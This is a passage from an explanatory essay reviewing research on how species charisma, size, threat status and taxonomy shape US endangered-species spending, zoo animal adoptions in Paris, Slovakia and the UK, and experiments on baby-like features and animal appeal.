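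The bias against invertebrates is probably worse than these odds suggest. About 60 per cent of the species in the catalogue have no known threat status, and hardly any of those species are listed. Nearly all of them are invertebrates, plants or fungi.

Among listed species, amphibians received more than five times as much money as comparable invertebrates and more than six times as much as comparable plants. Spending on a species also roughly doubled with each additional administrative region it lived in. Widespread species had a similar advantage in the European Union's LIFE programme.

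The official priorities had smaller effects than in Borck's data. Each step up the Service's three-step threat scale was associated with about 15 per cent more money, compared with 24 to 39 per cent in Borck's models, although his estimates were much less precise. Conflict with development still raised spending, but by about 30 per cent instead of fourfold. The two studies cover different sets of species and use different models, so the smaller effects don't show that officials changed their behaviour.

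Moore and colleagues replaced body length with a different measure of popularity, how often a species' name appears in English-language books. This measure had no significant effect on listing. Typical changes in how often books used a species' scientific name would alter its funding by only about half a per cent, or around $200 a year for the median species.

| Pattern | Metrick and Weitzman | Borck | Moore and colleagues |
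|---|---|---|---|
| Greater danger makes listing more likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Larger species get more money | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Safer species get more money | Yes | Yes | Not tested with the same score |
| Conflict with development brings more money | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a smaller effect |
| Distinctive species get more money | Little sign of it | No | No |
| Vertebrates get more than invertebrates and plants | Not modelled | Not modelled | Yes |

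The original study's two most striking results, about size and safety, held up in Borck's data but remain untested in the newer data. The preference for vertebrates is the firmest evidence of a taxonomic bias. It is much broader than a preference for cute animals, since it also benefits suckers and minnows.

Moore and colleagues estimate that, if the bias lasts, 5°C of warming would add 690 species to the list, while another 2,800 would become critically imperilled without being listed. Most of the unlisted species would be plants and invertebrates.

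### Salmon

Critics of this spending usually point to famous animals. *Economic Value, the Value of Economists, and the Meaning of Life*, an economist's column on Econlib, says that "glamour species" such as Florida panthers, California condors, whooping cranes, grizzly bears and bald eagles received a disproportionate share. But the column divides the spending on each species by its population, which makes any very rare animal look expensive.

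Of those five, only the bald eagle and the grizzly bear are among the 25 species with the highest total spending from 1993 to 2016. The amounts and percentages that Moore and colleagues give imply that spending on all species totaled about $24 billion in 2017 dollars. The top 25 received nearly three-quarters of it.

| Group within the top 25 | Species | Spending, 1993–2016 | Share of all spending |
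|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon and trout | 6 | $10.9 billion | 46% |
| Other fish | 5 | $1.6 billion | 7% |
| Birds | 7 | $2.6 billion | 11% |
| Mammals | 6 | $1.9 billion | 8% |
| Reptiles | 1 | $0.5 billion | 2% |

Chinook salmon and steelhead, a trout that migrates to the sea, together accounted for about a third of all spending. Chinook alone received about 20 times as much money as the grizzly bear. The pallid sturgeon, a little-known river fish, received twice as much as the bald eagle.

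Commerce is a better candidate than cuteness for explaining the spending on salmon. Moore and colleagues note that salmon are unusual among endangered species because they are valuable to commercial and recreational fishers. Salmon also have spiritual and cultural importance for the Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest, a kind of attachment that has nothing to do with baby-like features.

Law and dams probably account for much of the rest. Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before making decisions that could threaten a listed species. Salmon and steelhead migrate through rivers with large federal dams, so agencies have to spend money on them regardless of how staff feel about the fish. The Fish and Wildlife Service provides only about 15 per cent of the reported spending, so a ranking it wrote to guide its own budget would have limited influence on the total.

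Surveys of the public also suggest that agencies don't simply follow public affection. Moore and colleagues collected 48 estimates of willingness to pay, the amount people say they would give to protect a species, covering 36 listed species. For most of these species, the combined amount was 10 to 100 times what agencies spent. Salmon and their relatives were the major exception, because spending on them was unusually high compared with what people said they would pay. They would get a smaller share if public affection alone determined spending.

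Moore and colleagues had to leave most of the salmon out of their spending models because they lacked data on the fish's range, and they excluded several other heavily funded species for similar reasons. The excluded species in the top 25 alone received more than half of all the money. The models therefore cover only spending on the remaining species, and their weak result for popularity is little evidence of how it affected the biggest items in the budget.

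Appeal and legal conflict are also hard to separate completely. Borck quotes a 2002 newspaper report about environmental groups that sued the government for refusing to list Puget Sound's killer whales. People who love an animal are more likely to go to court for it, and a lawsuit can force agencies to spend money. An obscure cavefish could benefit from the same law, but only if somebody cared enough to invoke it. The conflict code doesn't record why a dispute arose, so some of its effect on spending could come indirectly from people's affection for the species.

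### Noah's Ark

So far the comparison has been with the government's own ranking, which ignores cost. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, set out a ranking for a conservation budget that can't cover every species, with Noah's limited space as the metaphor. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains its terms:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

- R is the priority of a project. Noah boards the species with the highest R first.
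- D is the distinctiveness of the species, meaning how much diversity would disappear with it.
- U is its direct utility to people, which includes both usefulness and affection.
- ΔP is how much the project would raise the probability that the species survives.
- C is the cost of the project.

Like the baseline of extinction prevented per dollar, the formula includes how much a project would improve a species' chances of survival, but not how endangered the species is.

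A species is more distinctive when it has no close relatives. In *What to Preserve?*, Weitzman (1993) used the world's 15 crane species as an example. He gave the whooping crane and the Siberian crane the same 35 per cent chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years. The whooping crane is at a genetic distance of 29 on his scale from the Eurasian crane, which is in little danger. The Siberian crane's nearest relative is at a distance of 107, so losing the Siberian crane would remove more genetic diversity that no other species carries.

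The underlying model can give a surprising answer. Suppose two related species have survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the same money could raise either by 0.01. Marginal Revolution reports that Weitzman's answer is to help the safer one. The reason is that the two species share some genes, and those genes survive if either species does. If the species have equally valuable unique genes and their fates are independent, the gain for each unit of extra survival probability is:

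helping the safe species: unique genes + shared genes × (1 − 0.01)

helping the endangered species: unique genes + shared genes × (1 − 0.99)

Helping the endangered species does almost nothing for the shared genes, because the safe species will almost certainly preserve them anyway. The endangered species has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, which would leave only the safe species to carry those genes, so helping the safe species makes them a little more secure.

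Weitzman also showed that the best plan in his model always gives maximum protection to a favoured group of species and minimum protection to the rest.

Both results weaken some common complaints about US spending. Spending nearly three-quarters of the money on 25 species isn't necessarily a mistake, even if some of them are fairly safe. But the results don't justify the choice of those particular species. The grizzly bear and the sand skink share few genes that other animals lack, so protecting the bear wouldn't preserve the skink's lineage if the skink died out.

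### Is affection a bias or a value?

Suppose a popular species A has D = 2 and U = 8, and a $10 million project would raise its chance of survival by 5 percentage points. An obscure species B has D = 6 and U = 1, and a $2 million project would raise its chance by 40 points. With costs in millions of dollars, the scores are:

A: (2 + 8) × 0.05 / 10 = 0.05

B: (6 + 1) × 0.4 / 2 = 1.4

B ranks well ahead of A because its project is cheaper and more effective, even though people like A eight times as much. But the formula doesn't limit U, and A ranks first once its U passes 278. With a U of 300, for example, A's score is (2 + 300) × 0.05 / 10 = 1.51.

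U is a sum over everyone who cares, so a value of 300 doesn't require much affection from each person. If D and U are also in millions of dollars, 100 million households that each valued the survival of A at $3 would give a U of 300. The original value of 8 would be eight cents per household.

Weitzman considers affection a legitimate benefit, as long as people don't confuse it with diversity. In *What to Preserve?* he remarks that people often cite diversity as a reason to save the whooping crane when they really mean that it is beautiful or majestic. He considers those qualities important and says planners can add their value to that of diversity. Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, call the "fuzziness of the objective function" the core issue in preserving biodiversity, because nobody has settled what conservation should maximise. Harvard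 Magazine quotes their view that if the spending doesn't reflect a reasoned calculation, it needs fixing, and if it does, we should be honest that we want charismatic animals to dominate.

In the formula, affection for grizzly bears is a value if it enters through U, where everyone can see its weight. It becomes a bias if it distorts the other terms, as when officials who like bears overestimate what a bear project will achieve or ignore its cost. A preference for popular animals can therefore be reasonable even if much of the spending on them is wasteful.

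U is hard to measure. The willingness-to-pay studies that Moore and colleagues collected covered three invertebrates, one plant and no amphibians, so for most neglected species nobody has asked people what they would pay. B's U could also be low because people have never heard of it. If the same 100 million households learned about B and decided its survival was also worth $3 to them, its score would rise to 61.2, about 40 times A's. A ranking based on people's existing affection would therefore favor species that have already had publicity.

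Another objection is that the Endangered Species Act doesn't allow affection as a reason for listing a species, even if affection is a real benefit. Borck considers science and popular appeal both defensible goals but says they are incompatible. He recommends that the Service and its partners bring experts and politicians together to resolve the contradiction. Affection is easier to defend as a reason for spending, because taxpayers are then paying for something they want.

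Someone who cares about the animals' own suffering will have a different complaint. U measures only what people get out of a species, so an animal's pain affects the formula only if it bothers a human.

Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009) designed New Zealand's project prioritisation protocol, which multiplies a project's benefit by its chance of success and by a weight for the species' value, then divides by cost. They tried it on projects for 32 threatened species. Considering cost and the chance of success let the budget cover substantially more species than ranking by threat or value alone. The budget covered 16 projects when every species had the same weight and 11 when more valued species had higher weights.

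## Animal adoptions at the Paris zoo

The willingness-to-pay figures for American species come from surveys, whose respondents didn't have to pay anything, whereas zoo adoption schemes record actual payments. *Human preferences for species conservation* (Colléony, Clayton and colleagues, 2016) analysed a scheme that the Paris Zoological Park set up in late 2013, a few months before the zoo reopened after a long renovation.

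Adopting an animal at the Paris zoo means sponsoring it for a year. Donors chose from 29 individual animals, such as Aramis the jaguar and Tegu the tarantula, and gave as much as they liked. The zoo suggested amounts from €15 to €1,000 and offered better benefits for larger gifts. By the end of February 2015, 10,066 people had made 10,929 adoptions and given €613,021, an average of about €56 per adoption.

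The zoo presented the programme as support for conservation in the wild, so the researchers treated each gift as the donor's willingness to pay to conserve that species. This is a generous reading, since donors could also deduct 66 per cent of the gift from their income tax, and such schemes often offer free tickets or a chance to meet the keepers.

### How the researchers scored the animals

Colléony and colleagues measured charisma by the average number of Google searches for the species in France during 2014. They used the Red List to code threat from 1 (least concern) to 5 (critically endangered). They ranked the animals by evolutionary distance from humans, with other primates at 1, carnivores at 2 and the tarantula last at 9. They also recorded the first letter of each animal's name, because the website listed the animals alphabetically. Zoo staff told them that nobody had chosen the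 names with the alphabet in mind.

Like other counts of web searches, the charisma score may reflect familiarity more than appeal. It also covers the year the zoo reopened and sold most of the adoptions, so publicity for the zoo could have increased both searches and adoptions. The paper doesn't explain how searches for jaguars and pumas were separated from searches for the Jaguar and Puma brands.

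### Which animals people chose

The researchers fitted one statistical model to the number of adopters per animal and another to the size of each gift. The table gives the main coefficients with their standard errors. A coefficient at least twice its standard error is generally distinguishable from zero.

| Predictor | Number of adopters | Size of gift |
|---|---|---|
| More charismatic (Google searches) | 0.367 ± 0.146 | −0.043 ± 0.016 |
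| More threatened | 0.090 ± 0.144 | 0.004 ± 0.009 |
| More distant from humans | −0.223 ± 0.156 | −0.051 ± 0.017 |
| Name later in the alphabet | −0.314 ± 0.140 | −0.020 ± 0.009 |
| Variance explained by the model | 54% | 0.2% |

Charismatic animals and those with names early in the alphabet attracted more adopters. A species' extinction risk and its evolutionary distance from humans had no clear effect on how many people adopted it.

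The paper doesn't give the units of these coefficients, but the standard errors are about what one would expect if the model used natural logarithms and measured each predictor in standard deviations. In that case, animals one standard deviation higher on charisma had about 44 per cent more adopters, and those one standard deviation higher on threat had about 9 per cent more. Animals one standard deviation later in the alphabet had about 27 per cent fewer.

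The jaguar, giraffe, lynx, wolf and lion together received half of all adoptions. The wolf and the European otter had 1,510 between them, although neither species is globally threatened. The only fish, an arapaima called Zyko, had 26. It was also listed last, so it's hard to say how much of its low total was due to its being a fish.

### Did less popular animals get larger gifts?

More surprisingly, people who adopted less charismatic animals gave slightly more each. If the units are as described above, a one-standard-deviation drop in charisma raised the gift by about 4 per cent, or a little over €2.

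This effect is tiny. The model explained only 0.2 per cent of the variance, so knowing which animal somebody adopted barely helps predict how much they gave. The model covered 9,669 people who had adopted a single animal, and in a sample that large even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

Average gifts, calculated from the zoo's totals, show how untidy the pattern is.

| Animal | Adoptions | Money raised | Average gift |
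|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 1,479 | €89,152 | €60 |
| Giraffe | 1,463 | €73,550 | €50 |
| Greater bamboo lemur | 345 | €24,005 | €70 |
| White rhinoceros | 269 | €19,195 | €71 |
| False tomato frog | 185 | €7,969 | €43 |
| European pond turtle | 110 | €8,622 | €78 |
| Madagascar tree boa | 91 | €3,387 | €37 |
| Griffon vulture | 60 | €5,041 | €84 |

The vulture had the highest average of all 29 animals and the boa had the lowest, though both were among the least adopted. A few generous people could account for the vulture's lead. If two of its 60 adoptions had been at the €1,000 level, the other 58 would have averaged only €52. Across the ten most adopted animals the average gift was €56, and across the ten least adopted it was €55. (Adoptions are not the same as Google searches, so this doesn't contradict the model.)

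Colléony and colleagues suggest that some committed donors chose neglected animals to make up for everyone else's preferences. Their questionnaire, which 2,134 donors completed, provides little evidence for this. Donors who were more worried about biodiversity were no more likely to choose less charismatic animals, and they didn't give significantly more money. Donors who had grown up in the countryside did tend to choose less charismatic animals and ones more distant from humans, but they didn't give more either.

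Another possibility is that popular animals attract more casual donors, who give modest amounts. The experiment in *Seeing red but acting green* fits this fairly well, because more people donated after watching videos about lions than about bats, but their gifts were not larger.

Slightly larger gifts did not come close to making up for having fewer adopters. The jaguar raised almost 18 times as much money as the vulture.

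Animals more closely related to humans also tended to receive larger gifts. Gifts for the four primates on the list averaged €64, while those for the boa, the chameleon and the tarantula averaged between €37 and €40. The turtle and the vulture don't fit this pattern, and the result comes from the same model that explained almost none of the variance.

### Does charisma trump threat?

The paper's data support the claim that charisma had a detectable effect and threat didn't, which is weaker than its subtitle, "Animal charisma trumps endangered status". To show that charisma mattered more, the researchers would have had to compare the two effects directly. The coefficients differ by 0.277, with a standard error of about 0.2 if the two estimates are roughly independent, so the difference isn't detectable by the same rule of thumb. The plausible range for the effect of threat is about −0.2 to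 0.4, which includes the estimate for charisma.

The estimates are this imprecise because the model compares only 29 animals, regardless of how many people adopted them. Four of the animals are cats (the jaguar, lynx, lion and puma), and if Parisians like cats in general, those four are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

The zoo also chose the list, which included 20 mammals, one amphibian and no snails. Mammals made up 69 per cent of the list and received 88 per cent of the adoptions, a representation ratio of about 1.3. That bias would be very mild compared with the bias in international grants, but donors could choose only among animals that the zoo had already decided to keep and promote.

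About half of the people who answered the questionnaire had bought an adoption for somebody else or received one as a gift. Someone adopting a giraffe for a niece is probably thinking about the niece's favourite animal, so the choice is weak evidence of which species the buyer would save from extinction.

Still, it is striking that a species' threat status had no clear effect on adoptions in a conservation programme. The zoo displayed each species' Red List status on its website and at the enclosures. Of the donors who answered the questionnaire, 37 per cent belonged to environmental or animal protection organisations, compared with 11 per cent of the French public. Yet when donors ranked their reasons for adopting, the species' endangered status made up only 11 per cent of the top-three reasons, while support for the zoo's conservation mission made up 25 per cent.

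Many donors may therefore have wanted to support conservation in general and then picked an animal they liked. This would be reasonable if they expected the zoo to pool the money and spend it where it was most needed. The paper doesn't report whether the €89,152 raised through Aramis went to jaguars, so it's hard to tell whether the donors' preferences left less money for the frog.

### Zoos in Slovakia and the United Kingdom

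Two later studies covered more zoos. *Factors Influencing the Sponsoring of Animals in Slovak Zoos* (Fančovičová, Prokop and colleagues, 2021) used 2018 records from all four zoos in Slovakia, which kept 813 species between them. Unlike the Paris study, it included animals that nobody had sponsored. For *Predictors of animal sponsorship to support zoo-based conservation activities*, Doarks and Arbuckle counted the sponsors of 187 species at seven zoos in the United Kingdom, partly by reading the names on plaques. They had no figures for money raised, but prices within each zoo varied little, so the number of sponsors should be a decent guide to income.

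| | Paris | Slovakia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charisma or rated appeal | More adopters, slightly smaller gifts | No clear effect among mammals | Not tested |
| Greater threat | No clear effect | No clear effect on being sponsored, but more money for mammals | No clear effect |
| Larger body | Not tested | No clear effect among mammals | No clear effect |
| Closeness to humans | No clear effect on adopters, slightly larger gifts | No clear effect among mammals | No clear effect |
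| Earlier place on the list | More adopters | Not tested | More sponsors |

The Slovak zoos had sponsors for 15 per cent of their vertebrate entries (a species kept at two zoos counts twice) but for only one of their 71 invertebrate entries, an emperor scorpion. Mammals were more likely to have a sponsor than birds, fish or amphibians, though the difference between mammals and reptiles was not statistically significant. Mammals also received the most money on average. But among mammals, a species' appeal score, based on a survey, did not predict whether people sponsored it. Neither the chimpanzees nor the orangutans had a sponsor, while a donkey and a wild boar were among the ten best-funded mammals. Black swans had the largest average contribution, €4,550.

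Of the three studies, only the Slovak one found that threatened species received more money, and only among mammals. The researchers analysed amounts in euros with a model designed for counting events, which may treat one gift of €3,000 like 3,000 separate events and so exaggerate how certain the result is. Threatened mammals also had much higher appeal scores than other mammals, so the effects of threat status and appeal are hard to separate. A third of the sponsored vertebrates had only corporate sponsors, and the zoos spent most of the money on feeding the animals, so these donors may have had different aims from the Paris zoo's donors.

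In the UK data, species of least concern had about a third fewer sponsors than critically endangered ones, after adjusting for the model's other variables, but the range of uncertainty includes no difference. Threat level could still have a moderate effect on sponsorship that even a sample of seven zoos is too small to detect.

Larger species received more government money in Borck's American data, but neither the Slovak nor the UK zoo study found a clear effect of body mass. This may be partly because of which animals they compared. The Slovak test covered only mammals, and the UK model accounted for how closely the species were related. Doarks and Arbuckle note that most large animals were relatively well sponsored, but that large carnivores did not consistently do better than small ones. Size could therefore affect which groups people like without much affecting which species they choose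 within a group.

Evolutionary relatedness accounted for about 95 per cent of the variance in the UK model, and differences between zoos for only about 3 per cent. Carnivores, crocodilians, and the group that includes horses, rhinos and tapirs did well. Once the model had accounted for an animal's group, its species made no detectable difference. This doesn't explain why people prefer some groups, because related animals share faces, fur and behaviour as well as ancestors. Experiments on appearance are better at separating these factors.

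The Paris totals are partly consistent with this. Eight of the 29 animals there were carnivores in the evolutionary sense, which includes otters and sea lions, and they received half of the adoptions. But the zebra, rhino and tapir each received fewer adoptions than the average animal. Carnivores averaged 688 adoptions, compared with 262 for primates. A score for distance from humans would miss a preference like this, because it can only capture appeal that rises or falls steadily with distance.

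The studies are harder to reconcile on mammals as a whole. Mammals did best in Slovakia and dominated the adoptions in Paris, but the UK study found well-sponsored groups within most major groups of animals, including the crocodilians among reptiles.

### The top of the list

The effect of list order is the only specific finding shared by Paris and the UK. In Paris, the two most adopted animals were Aramis the jaguar and Adeline the giraffe, whose names both begin with A. They might have been the most adopted anyway, and with 29 animals such a coincidence could produce much of the apparent effect. The UK result makes coincidence less likely, because those lists used the common names of species instead of the animals' own names. Each place further down the alphabetical list was associated with about 0.9 per cent fewer sponsors, so a species 20 places lower would be expected to have about 16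 per cent fewer.

Neither study randomised the order. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) studied a weekly email that announces new economics papers in an effectively random order. Readers were about 30 per cent more likely to view, download and later cite the papers at the top. The researchers suggest that busy people skim the first few items, and zoo donors may do the same. Smithsonian Magazine describes a similar pattern on the website of EDGE, a conservation programme, where species shown higher up attracted more interest from potential donors.

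Doarks and Arbuckle recommend that zoos which reserve each donation for the chosen species list their priority species first or change the order regularly. This costs almost nothing, but its effect is limited. They estimate that moving a frog from 40th place to first would bring it about 42 per cent more sponsors. In Paris, a gain of that size would have raised the tomato frog from 185 adoptions to about 263, still fewer than the wolverine had from near the bottom of the list.

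## Experiments on baby faces, body size and likeness to humans

Experimenters, unlike researchers who study zoo records, can change an animal's face and keep everything else about it the same. Psychologists have done this with human babies and pets, and a few researchers have tried similar methods with wild and invented species.

### Lorenz's baby schema

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that certain features of small children trigger an instinct to look after them. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, translate his list from the German. The list includes a large head with a domed forehead, large eyes below the middle of the skull, chubby cheeks, short thick limbs, a rounded body and soft, elastic skin. Lorenz later added clumsy movement.

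Most later researchers have studied only the face, and they usually add a small nose and mouth, which Lorenz didn't mention. His best-known drawing contrasts cute heads with less cute ones, but people tend to misread it as a contrast between young and adult animals. Only the human pair shows a child beside an adult. The others pair a jerboa with a hare, a Pekinese with a hound, and a robin with a golden oriole, all full-grown. Lorenz's claim was about shape, not age, which is why it could matter for conservation. An adult koala might trigger the response, while a young animal with the wrong proportions might not.

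Lorenz relied on what he saw and took no measurements. Kawaguchi and Waller add that researchers now use the term "baby schema" in two ways. Some mean infants as opposed to adults, and others mean the degree to which a face has infant-like features, so one adult can have more of the baby schema than another. If people prefer kittens to cats, the reason may be these features or anything else that distinguishes kittens from cats, so researchers have to alter the features themselves to find out.

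### Altered photographs of infants

In 1977, Sternglanz and colleagues varied the size and position of facial features. According to *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, they found that a large forehead, a small chin and large eyes made a baby's face look cute. Glocker, Langleben and colleagues did the same with photographs of real infants in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (2009). They changed face width, forehead length, and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth to make a more infantile and a less infantile version of the same child. The rest of the portrait stayed the same, so any difference in ratings had to come from the proportions.

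Glocker and colleagues asked 122 undergraduates how cute each baby was and how much they wanted to take care of it. The more infantile versions scored higher on both questions than the unaltered photographs and the less infantile versions. According to a press release on the German service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, women and men both found the more infantile faces cuter, but only the women were more willing to look after the cuter babies.

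Participants rated their wish to care on a questionnaire, and none of them had to look after a baby. Kawaguchi and Waller cite real-life observations that are consistent with these ratings. Mothers of more attractive infants play with them more affectionately, and premature babies whom nurses rated as more attractive thrive better. But some premature babies may look more attractive because they are already doing well.

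Researchers using this method also choose the features in advance and change them together, so the results don't show which ones matter. Kawaguchi and Waller cite several studies in which eye size alone had little to do with cuteness. Another study started from people's ratings and found that the cutest babies had wide foreheads, small chins, round features and big smiles, though smiles aren't on Lorenz's list.

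### Dogs, cats and other faces

Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, extended the method to dogs and cats. They made two versions of each of 24 portraits and kept every altered feature within two standard deviations of the average for that kind of face, so the animals still looked normal. Thirty-two British children aged three to six and 58 undergraduates rated the faces from 1 (not cute) to 5 (very cute).

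| Face | Children: more / less infantile version | Adults: more / less infantile version |
|---|---|---|
| Human adult | 2.7 / 2.5 | 2.4 / 2.2 |
| Human infant | 3.5 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 3.0 |
| Adult dog | 3.7 / 3.7 | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Puppy | 3.8 / 3.5 | 4.1 / 4.0 |
| Adult cat | 3.6 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 2.7 |
| Kitten | 3.9 / 3.6 | 3.8 / 3.9 |

Averaged over the six rows, the more infantile proportions raised the rating by 0.2 points in both groups, about a fifth of the typical standard deviation between raters. The effect is statistically clear but small. The kind of animal mattered far more, with both groups rating an adult dog more than a point above an adult human.

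Borgi and colleagues found no significant difference between species in the effect of the altered proportions. Still, the undergraduates responded most to the human infants, and they rated the less infantile kittens slightly higher than the more infantile ones. A study of 90 people could easily miss a real difference between species. The alterations were subtle by design, much smaller than the natural differences between, for example, a koala and a vulture.

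In a separate experiment, 50 children saw the two versions of each face side by side for six seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. On average, they looked longer at the more infantile version, mainly when the face belonged to an adult. Borgi and colleagues admit that the children may have looked longer at those faces because an adult with a baby's proportions was new to them.

In *Isn't It Cute*, 57 people reacted more positively to cars whose fronts had been given baby-like proportions, such as larger headlights. Their reactions were measured partly from their facial muscles. The response can therefore occur even when its object, like a car, needs no parental care.

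Infant-like proportions don't make every face look cuter. Kawaguchi and Waller describe a study of Barbary macaques in which people thought the monkeys with more of the baby schema looked healthier and more female, but not cuter or younger. A newer paper, *Beyond the baby schema*, calls the wider application of the idea "still controversial".

Some evidence suggests that people find young animals cuter when the animals need parental care. Kruger showed people photographs of young birds and reptiles, some from species that care for their young and some from species whose young fend for themselves. People saw the dependent ones as more infant-like and were keener to interact with them. But a chick's dependence on its parents has little to do with whether its species is dying out, so a response that suits parents could be a poor guide for conservation donors.

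### Edited photographs of wild species

Glocker's and Borgi's experiments didn't involve money or wild animals. Shaw, Dunn and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Using photo editing to understand the impact of species aesthetics*. They had editors alter photographs of a numbat, a pignose frog, an Indian pangolin, an aye-aye (a lemur with very long fingers) and a kākāpō (a flightless parrot) to suit common tastes. According to Defector's *Honey, They Yassified A Kākāpō!*, the editors enlarged the eyes, brightened the colours, tidied the fur or feathers and played down the aye-aye's fingers.

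Participants divided an imaginary £5,000 among three animals. One was popular, such as an elephant, and one was unpopular, such as the Hispaniolan solenodon, which resembles a shrew with a hairless snout. The third was one of the five test species, shown in either its original or its edited photograph. Deakin University's *Animal beauty is in the eye of the ... Photoshop expert* (2024) reports that the median amount given to the test species was £500 lower with the original photographs.

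This is good evidence that appearance can change how people say they would divide money, because the species stayed the same and only the picture changed. It is weaker evidence about the baby schema, because the editors changed several things at once, including making the colours brighter, which has nothing to do with babies. Diogo Veríssimo, one of the researchers, told Defector that the sample was fairly small and that all five species were already relatively charismatic. It is not known whether bigger eyes would also help less charismatic animals, such as leeches.

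In focus groups, however, people with more conservation expertise felt more empathy for the unedited animals and found the edited ones unsettling. One participant said of the edited kākāpō, "It just doesn't look real at all." A charity that retouched images of its animals might gain casual donors but annoy its most knowledgeable ones.

### Why so many favourites are predators

If charisma were mainly cuteness, people's favourite animals would look like babies. For *The twenty most charismatic species* (2018), Albert, Luque and Courchamp compiled a list of favourites from four sources. They asked 4,522 people in an online survey to name the ten wild animals they considered most charismatic, and put the same question to 224 schoolchildren in England, Spain and France. They also counted the animals on the homepages of zoos in the world's 100 largest cities and on the posters of Disney and Pixar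 films.

The tiger came first in the combined ranking, followed by the lion, the elephant and the giraffe. The leopard came fifth and the cheetah seventh. The other 14 animals on the list were the panda, polar bear, brown bear, wolf, gorilla, chimpanzee, zebra, rhinoceros, hippopotamus, koala, dolphin, blue whale, crocodile and great white shark. Eighteen of the 20 are mammals, and all but the koala are large. Ten are strict predators, several of which can kill a person.

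The people surveyed also described their chosen animals with any of six words: beautiful, cute, impressive, dangerous, rare and endangered. They chose beautiful, impressive and endangered most often. They described the koala as cute but not impressive, and the crocodile as dangerous but not beautiful. Nobody called the great white shark cute. Albert and colleagues conclude that an animal can be charismatic because it is endearing or because it is terrifying, and that no single set of traits fits all 20 animals.

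The list shows that an animal can be charismatic without being cute, but it can't show what makes an animal charismatic, because people described only the animals they had already named. They might have called a musk ox impressive just as often if anyone had asked. The conclusion that size and being a mammal matter most is based only on animals that made the list, with no comparison to those that didn't.

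Fame also complicates the results. Albert and colleagues accept that conservation campaigns may have created some of the charisma of the panda and the polar bear, and film posters are themselves advertising. The respondents were also an unusual group, since 87 per cent answered in French and 70 per cent were women, though their choices varied little with language or sex.

Albert and colleagues say that all of the species are endangered, and were surprised that people described only half of them that way. But the Red List classifies at least two, the wolf and the brown bear, as Least Concern.

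*Conservation inequality and the charismatic cat* (Macdonald and colleagues, 2015) studied the appeal of mammals. Albert and colleagues object that this study gave people a fixed selection of animals and told them the subject was conservation, both of which could influence their choices. But when Albert and colleagues let people name any animal, four of the top seven were big cats, so the popularity of cats doesn't seem to result from a researcher's choice of photographs.

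### Body size

Body size may be a good proxy for charisma, as Berti and colleagues concluded, but it doesn't necessarily cause it. Large animals are easier to see, more often dangerous, and more likely to appear in zoos and films, and any of these could make them popular.

*Mammalian Collection on Noah's Ark* gives an example of how hard it is to separate the effects of body size and beauty. It cites an earlier survey in which people were willing to pay more to conserve otters than water voles. Otters are much larger, but people also find them better looking. In the paper's own ranking of mammals by beauty, the otter's family came 34th and the water vole's came 73rd.

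In the same survey, a programme to conserve both otters and voles attracted less support than one for otters alone, although it offered just as much for otters. The paper suggests that the vole put people off, or that including two animals made the message more complicated. If the first explanation is right, adding an unattractive species to a fundraising appeal can make it less successful.

### Imaginary animals

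Researchers can make an imaginary animal any size, and it has no reputation from films or elsewhere to influence people's choices. In an experiment published in 2020, Polly Curtin and Sarah Papworth asked potential donors to choose between imaginary animals that differed in several features at once, then used the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. People preferred animals that were larger, had several colours and had cooler tones, such as blue. Forward-facing eyes and fur made no detectable difference.

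The result for eyes and fur counts against the **similarity-to-humans hypothesis**, the idea that people favour animals that resemble them. Evidence from real animals gives it some support. *Wildlife Photos on Social Media* cites research in which people showed more empathy for species with some likeness to humans, and it attributes the appeal of mammals to their forward-facing eyes and their care for their young. But mammals differ from frogs in many other ways, and eye position varied on its own only in the invented animals.

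Albert's list doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. The gorilla and the chimpanzee came tenth and eleventh, behind the elephant and the giraffe, whose eyes are on the sides of their heads. Closeness to humans also had no clear effect on how many people adopted an animal at the Paris zoo. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, because people may recognise a chimpanzee's facial expressions and behaviour, and a static picture of an unknown creature shows little of either.

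Two years later, the same researchers got a different result. In *Information about conservation status is more important than species appearance*, Papworth and Curtin (2022) surveyed people in the United States about real and imaginary animals. Appearance predicted preferences for the real animals but not for the imaginary ones. People preferred small and declining populations in both cases.

Papworth and Curtin reason that a built-in taste for certain features should apply to invented animals too. If it doesn't, appearance may matter in real animals because of what people already know or believe about them. On this view, people love tigers because they have learned to, not because tigers have stripes. The researchers advise charities not to reject a flagship species because of its looks.

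This conclusion is shaky because it conflicts with the 2020 experiment. The results may differ because people rely on size and colour when they have little other information, and pay less attention to them when they can also see that one population is collapsing. The second survey's failure to find a preference is also weaker evidence than finding one, since the survey may have been too small or too varied to detect a modest effect of appearance.

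Both studies report that their results can predict donations to charities for real species, but this doesn't show which study is right. Popular animals tend to be large and well known, and their declines tend to be publicised, so models that emphasise different features can make similar predictions.

### Surveys and shop counters

The preference for small, declining populations is hard to reconcile with the findings from the Paris zoo, where visitors could see each animal's threat status but it had no clear effect on adoptions. Part of the reason may be that people taking a survey are shown the population figures and have to base their choice on something on the screen, while distracted zoo visitors may never read the sign.

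Veríssimo, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Why do people donate to conservation?*, studied donations to collection boxes beside shop tills. Of the species traits they tested, only body mass affected how much customers gave, and its effect was small, although several of the other traits had mattered in earlier research. The researchers suggest that shoppers paid little attention to the information, and cite evidence that some donors ignore it completely. Even the most successful campaign averaged only about 20 Australian cents per customer, and people giving away loose change may not care which animal it helps.

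In online experiments, by contrast, an appealing species such as the polar bear raises more money than an unappealing one such as the stonefly, according to *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes*. Results from surveys and shop counters therefore differ for appeal as well as for threat. A survey can exaggerate the effect of any feature it draws attention to, such as a cute face or a falling population.

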